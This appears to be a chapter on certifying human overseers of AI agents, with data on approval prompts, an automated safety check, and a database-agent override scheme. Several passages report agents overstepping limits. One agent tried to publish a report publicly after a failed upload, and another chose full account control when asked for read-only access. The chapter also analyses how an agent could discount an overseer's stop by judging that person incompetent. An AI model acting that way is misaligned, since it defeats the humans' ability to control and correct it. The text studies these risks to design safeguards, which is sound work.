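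A person affected by a decision may know something that no overseer does. Between 2015 and 2019, under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and demanded money from those whose benefit claims did not fit the average. Someone who had worked for six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six could receive a bill. The recipients knew when they had worked, but the averaged figures did not show it, so an overseer looking at those figures could have passed every test and still approved the debt.

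Organisations may treat a certified overseer's approval as final, which is dangerous because even Ana lets 20 wrong outputs in 1,000 through. The people affected by these errors are the most likely to notice them. Their appeals should go to a different reviewer, since the person who approved a decision has a reason to defend it.

The skill requirement should fall on the reviewer, as it does in California's privacy rules. According to the National Law Review, the person who hears an appeal must consider the information the consumer provides, know how to interpret and use the system's output, and have the authority to change the decision. The business must confirm receipt of the appeal within 10 business days. The American memorandum similarly calls for timely human review, when appropriate, without unnecessary burdens on the person affected. A tier 2 certificate would suit these reviewers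 because they have to recognise a wrong decision and choose the right one.

An appeal that takes three months does not help a tenant who faces eviction in two weeks. Where waiting does little harm, filing an appeal should suspend the decision, which in effect gives everyone the power to stop it. Some people will appeal only to gain time, so automatic suspension suits a disputed debt better than a ban on someone the system has identified as dangerous. For such a ban, a quick initial check by a certified reviewer would be safer.

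Successful appeals can also improve the overseers' test, since each one involves an error that a reviewer has confirmed. But people rarely appeal decisions in their favour, so a test built only from appeals would contain many wrongful refusals and hardly any wrongful approvals.

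## Applying the conditions to AI agents

An appeal suits a single decision that somebody has time to review, but an AI agent may take a hundred actions before anyone looks at the first. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

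Much of what airlines and nuclear plants have learned about certifying people also applies to AI agents. A certificate for overseeing an agent should name the system and the kind of work, and the test should include surprises and false alarms. Restarting the agent should require more skill than stopping it. Some of the theory applies too. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) bases its account of how developers supervise coding agents on Sheridan's model of supervisory control, which engineers developed for much older machines.

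An AI agent's open-ended work is harder to cover in an examination. An examiner can list the likely emergencies of a Boeing 767, but an agent might repair a website one day and reconcile accounts the next. Its overseer also has less time for each decision. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

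Agents also change too often for a type rating to stay valid. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's rules assume an AI system has clear limits and a fairly stable level of risk. Type ratings depend on the same assumptions, which are more reasonable for aircraft than for AI agents.

Software has a large advantage over reactors and aircraft because people can copy it. An agent can first try its commands on a duplicate of the real database, and operators can often undo a mistake by restoring a backup. Designers can use duplicates and backups to make many wrong actions and wrong overrides nearly harmless.

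### Overseeing an agent that is better at the task

Agents can now do long pieces of skilled work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours (cited in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). When an agent is better at a task than its overseer, the overseer will probably make the result worse by replacing the agent's choices with their own.

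An agent can also do one part of a job well and fail at another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. With improved models and oversight tools, it did much better in the company's own offices. But when the Wall Street Journal tried the system in its own building, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and bought live fish. A certificate would therefore have to cover particular decisions in a particular setting, such as whether to give a customer a discount, rather than "running a shop" as a whole.

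People also know what they asked for, so they can notice when an agent does something else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervened, 65 per cent said that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34 per cent mentioned risky or destructive commands. Someone who could not write the agent's code can still notice that it has rebuilt the checkout page when they asked for a new font. A tier 1 test should include cases in which the agent skilfully does something other than what was asked.

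The Claude Code sessions suggest that a person may need only a working knowledge of the subject. Users whom the study rated as novices at their task had verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for those rated intermediate or higher. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time and others 29 per cent. This fits the evidence from bail judges that a job title is a poor guide to override skill.

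The finding is weaker than it looks from the number of sessions. Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made the user look more expert. Directing an agent well is also a different skill from catching its errors.

### How people oversee agents in practice

Oversight of a coding agent starts before the agent runs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who set limits during configuration, discuss the plan and keep checking afterwards, mostly using habits they developed themselves.

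Users' approval and interruption habits change with experience. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones, where a turn is the work the agent does after one message.

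Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but users still left about 91 turns in 100 uninterrupted. Neither shows that experienced users oversee the agent better, because nobody checked how often the interruptions were right. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

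Approval prompts are easier to study because a researcher can plant a bad one. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so this rate doesn't show how well users spot dangerous ones. To test that, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

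Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. Anthropic also gave no false override rate for the check, so its h/f can't be calculated from these results. If the testers rejected safe commands as often as ordinary users reject prompts, about 3 per cent of the time, a rough guess for their h/f is 4.5, close to Ben's.

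The same results show how much a person adds to the check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so it would have stopped 937 on its own. The testers caught 6 of the 116, which would have raised the total to 943. If they had been as good at spotting those commands as the rest, they would have caught about 16. A person who clicks through prompts is therefore a very weak second defence, and is weakest on the commands the check misses, where a second defence would matter.

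People did much better in an experiment on a simulated working day. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 34 participants approve or reject an agent's actions one at a time. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, so they caught about 60 per cent. But 7 of the day's 18 actions overstepped, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. The tasks and the people differed too, but the gap between 60 and 14 per cent suggests that an examination in which a third of the items are faults may overstate how well people catch faults when they are rarer.

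People who are careful in one part of their job are not reliably careful in the rest. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An action can do harm that never appears in the code, for example by reading a password file. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent), and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much the developers used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were also more likely than others to approve six of the seven types of action without close review. The data are self-reported, and the sample does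 not represent all developers. Even so, a course that only warns overseers about risks seems unlikely to change what they approve.

### Choosing the moments for a human decision

If people stop reading after 50 prompts, their employer should send them fewer. An international group of researchers, officials and AI company staff gave the same advice after meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The group assumes that nobody can approve every action in a long task, so it recommends human decisions at set points instead. Those points should depend on an action's risk, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone can reverse the action. Between those points, people can watch the agent as it works, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. They can give the agent more freedom if it proves reliable.

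Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could save a great deal of time. Anthropic's study of autonomy estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each. Approving all of them would take more than eight hours, while approving the irreversible 0.8 per cent would take four minutes. Even at ten minutes each, those eight actions would take 80 minutes. The true saving could be smaller, because an agent that works on a live database will probably take a higher share of irreversible actions, and because Claude itself classified the actions in the study.

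The plan is another good point for users to make a decision. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Some of those rejections may reflect taste, but they at least suggest that users read the plans.

An agent that has earned more freedom through a good record should not automatically keep it after an update, because the record belongs to the earlier version and may no longer be relevant. If it isn't, the employer should restore the old human checkpoints until the new version has its own record. Overseers will have had less practice while there were fewer checkpoints, so this is also a good time to test them.

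### Testing a person with AI help

Overseers will increasingly have an AI system to help them, which raises the question of whether they should be allowed to use it in the examination. Suppose candidates work with a check that flags 89 per cent of dangerous commands. A candidate who understands nothing and rejects whatever it flags would catch about 27 of 30 planted faults, an excellent score, without adding anything to the check.

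The examiner can prevent this by choosing cases on which the helper is wrong. For example, the helper might miss half the faults in the test and wrongly flag some of the sound actions. The candidate's score on these cases measures their own skill, while their score on a realistic mixture of cases measures how well they perform with the helper. The employer needs both scores because it will usually rely on the two together, but will have to rely on the person when the helper fails.

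Passing with help should be enough for tier 1, as long as the certificate lapses whenever the helper is out of service. For a takeover or a safeguard bypass, the candidate should also pass without help, because people tend to need these powers when they have reason to doubt the automated systems around them.

An update to the helper also counts as a change to the job. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check with synthetic cases and recommended improvements. The share of all attacks that the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated check caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. An overseer who had learned the old version's weaknesses would now have partly outdated knowledge of what the check misses.

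### A coding agent with access to a live database

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automated check is on. Suppose an online shop with six developers lets an agent maintain its ordering software, including the live database of customers, orders and stock. Eva supervises the agent's daily work. Farid, a senior developer, decides how the software should be built. Grace runs the database, and Henrik is in charge of security.

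| Override | Who may use it | Tier | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any employee | 0 | The agent loses its access to the database at once, and the database discards unfinished changes |
| Rejection | Eva | 1 | The action does not run, and Eva can also rule out the whole approach |
| Substitution | Farid | 2 | Farid's change replaces the agent's, after a trial on a copy of the database |
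| Takeover | Grace | 3 | The agent loses the power to change anything before Grace starts work |
| Safeguard bypass | Grace, with Henrik's agreement | 4 for both | The protection comes off for one task and returns automatically within an hour |

Letting anyone stop the agent is acceptable only if stopping it is safe. Databases help because they can group several changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. If a packer in the warehouse stops the agent halfway through a transaction, the shop continues with the last complete version of its data.

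Not every job fits into a transaction. An agent that converts two million customer records to a new format will usually work in batches, so stopping it could leave half of them in the old format. Before that job starts, Farid has to make sure the ordering software can read both formats. Rolling back the database also cannot undo an email or a card payment, so the agent should prepare these and send them last.

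Eva needs the power to reject more than a single command. If she blocks the command that deletes old orders, the agent may find another way to delete them. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check blocked it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that tools distinguish refusing one action from refusing an approach. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

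If Grace takes over and starts repairing records while the agent is still changing them, each may undo the other's work, much as the two Atlas pilots pulled and pushed against each other. The system should therefore cut off the agent first, then show Grace a list of the agent's most recent changes.

A safeguard bypass might lift the limit on how many records one command can delete, or give the agent administrator rights. The agent must not be able to make either change itself. In another of Anthropic's internal examples, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the account.

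Two people must agree before a bypass, before anyone permanently deletes data that has no backup, and before the agent restarts after a stop for suspected misbehaviour. For the restart, those two should be Farid and Grace, because Farid knows what the agent was meant to do and Grace can see what it did. The second person should record a view before learning the first person's, which might otherwise influence it.

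At three in the morning, there may be nobody certified on duty. The agent should then lose the power to change the live database, but it can keep preparing changes on a copy for Eva to review when she arrives. If the database fails, any employee on duty can start one recovery procedure that Grace has written and tested, such as switching to a standby copy. Everything else waits until Grace answers the phone. If she answers and Henrik does not, she should be able to bypass a safeguard alone when waiting would do serious harm, and explain it to him in the morning.

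The shop cannot avoid these gaps by certifying more people, because a two-person rule at all hours would take at least ten certified employees and the shop has six developers. It should limit work that might need a bypass to office hours. An employer that finds this too slow has a reason to redesign the safeguard, but not to let one tired person bypass it every night.

### An examination with thirty planted faults

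Suppose Eva takes the tier 1 examination, which shows her 330 of the agent's actions, 30 with planted faults and 300 sound. She catches 24 of the faults and wrongly overrides 6 of the sound actions. Her hit rate is 80 per cent and her false override rate is 2 per cent, so her h/f is 40. If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one prevents, she needs an h/f of 19 when the agent errs 5 per cent of the time and 99 when it errs 1 per cent of the time, so hers is high enough only in the first case.

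Those rates are only estimates. The exact binomial 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 61 to 92 per cent for her hit rate and from 0.7 to 4.3 per cent for her false override rate. The worst ends of the two intervals give a ratio of about 14, and the best ends give about 125. On this cautious reading, the examination result is not enough to tell whether she clears either threshold. A common approximation for the ratio gives a narrower range, from about 18 to 90, which would rule out her clearing the threshold of 99 but leave a little doubt about whether she clears 19.

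Most of the uncertainty comes from the six false overrides, because measuring the rate of a rare mistake takes many trials. Suppose Eva again catches 24 of 30 faults but makes no false overrides. The table gives the number of sound actions the examination would need for her worst-case ratio to clear the threshold.

| Agent's error rate | h/f needed at equal costs | Sound actions needed, with no false overrides | Length of the examination at 30 seconds an action |
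|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 113 | Just over an hour |
| 1% | 99 | 593 | About 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 999 | About 6,000 | About 50 hours |

A better agent needs an overseer with a lower false override rate, and it takes a longer examination to show that the rate is low enough. Even these lengths are optimistic, because they assume that the candidate makes no false overrides. Someone who really has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false override rate of 0.4 per cent has a ratio of 200, twice what an agent with a 1 per cent error rate requires, but would have only about a 9 per cent chance of getting through 593 sound actions without overriding one. An examination that allowed a few false overrides would have to be much longer.

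The shop can shorten the examination by making Eva's mistakes less harmful. Suppose a needless rejection does a tenth as much harm as a correct one prevents, because the agent tries the change on a copy and asks again. The threshold at a 1 per cent error rate then falls from 99 to 9.9, which Eva's worst-case ratio of 14 exceeds. The same result would not justify letting her substitute her own changes, because a mistake there can do as much harm as one of the agent's.

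Eva's score may also overstate how well she catches faults at work. One action in 11 was faulty in the examination, compared with one in 100 or fewer at work, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands that appeared once in a session. A better method is to plant occasional faults in her ordinary work and block any she misses from running. Airport scanners already test security staff in a similar way by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real luggage. The results would build up over months without a 50-hour examination, and would include days when she was bored. But each new version of the agent would restart part of the count, so a shop that updates every month may never collect enough results.

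### Who checks the certificate

When Eva rejects an action or Grace takes over, something has to confirm that they have the authority. A separate access system, like those companies use to decide who may open which files, is much safer for this than the agent itself, even though the agent is already reading their messages.

In the off-switch game, a robot does better by bypassing a person who errs often enough. A certification scheme would give an agent evidence that a person errs that often. It could reason that Eva's certificate covers last month's version, or that she failed her first attempt, and carry on despite her override. The agent would also use the same judgement to choose its action and to assess the person stopping it. An agent that has gone wrong believes its action is right, so it would see correct overrides as mistakes and rate the people who made the most of them as the least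 competent.

AI systems can already assess people's expertise. For a study of expertise, Anthropic had Claude rate users on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. This measure is sensible for research on hundreds of thousands of sessions, but if it determined a person's authority over an agent, the agent could reduce that authority by disagreeing with them.

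The agent would sometimes be right to doubt the person stopping it. Somebody might stop it halfway through restoring lost orders, or a thief might be using Eva's account. The agent can warn that person on the screen about what a stop will interrupt, as long as the stop takes effect without waiting for them to read the warning. A thief who can only stop the agent will delay the shop's work, while one who can restart it or remove a safeguard could do great damage. The access system should therefore require strong proof of identity to restart the agent or remove a safeguard, but none to stop it. If the agent doubts a person, it can do less, such as holding a deletion until a second person approves, but it should never use that doubt as a reason to continue after a stop.

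Agents also misjudge what people have authorised, as Claude did when it sought full control of an account after a request for read-only access. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. An agent can infer too much permission from a conversation, so the shop's design permits a bypass only through an entry in the access system signed by Grace and Henrik. No wording in an instruction can replace that entry.

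The same separation should apply to the examination. An AI system can help generate planted faults, but if the agent's own model chose them all, it might leave out the kinds of mistake it cannot detect. People who do not report to the agent's developer should choose some of the faults and keep the answers.

### What developers' rules say about stopping

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the revision adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or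 stop them.

The Model Spec uses a *chain of command* to determine whose instructions count, and nobody's place in it depends on a test of skill. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In March 2026, OpenAI said it wants models to follow this chain even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case, and gave human autonomy as a reason.

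Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more room for the model to disagree. Claude may object to an instruction and decline to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it may not use deception or sabotage, or resist shutdown or retraining, to get its way. If it has strong evidence that its overseers are illegitimate, for instance because somebody has stolen the model, it should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist being shut down. Anthropic says it does not want Claude's judgements about the people in charge to license the prohibited behaviour, which is very close to the case against letting an agent assess its overseer's competence.

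The two documents therefore take similar positions on stopping, but for different reasons. OpenAI's relies more on the order of authority, and Anthropic's relies more on limiting how the model may disagree. Both are compatible with a certification scheme that a company enforces outside the model.

Published rules describe what a developer is aiming for, and training may fall short of it. The rules may also be clearest in cases where there is least doubt about what to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have answers that several considerations all support, so they teach little about hard cases. A hard case for the shop would be an order to stop in the middle of urgent work, given by someone the agent has good reason to think is mistaken.

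Both documents also focus mostly on the developer, the businesses that build on its models and the people who use them. The packer who sees every item on the website priced at zero may be none of these. The agent might treat a message from the packer as information that it could weigh and set aside. The stop button in the warehouse should therefore cut off the agent's access to the database without requiring the model's agreement.
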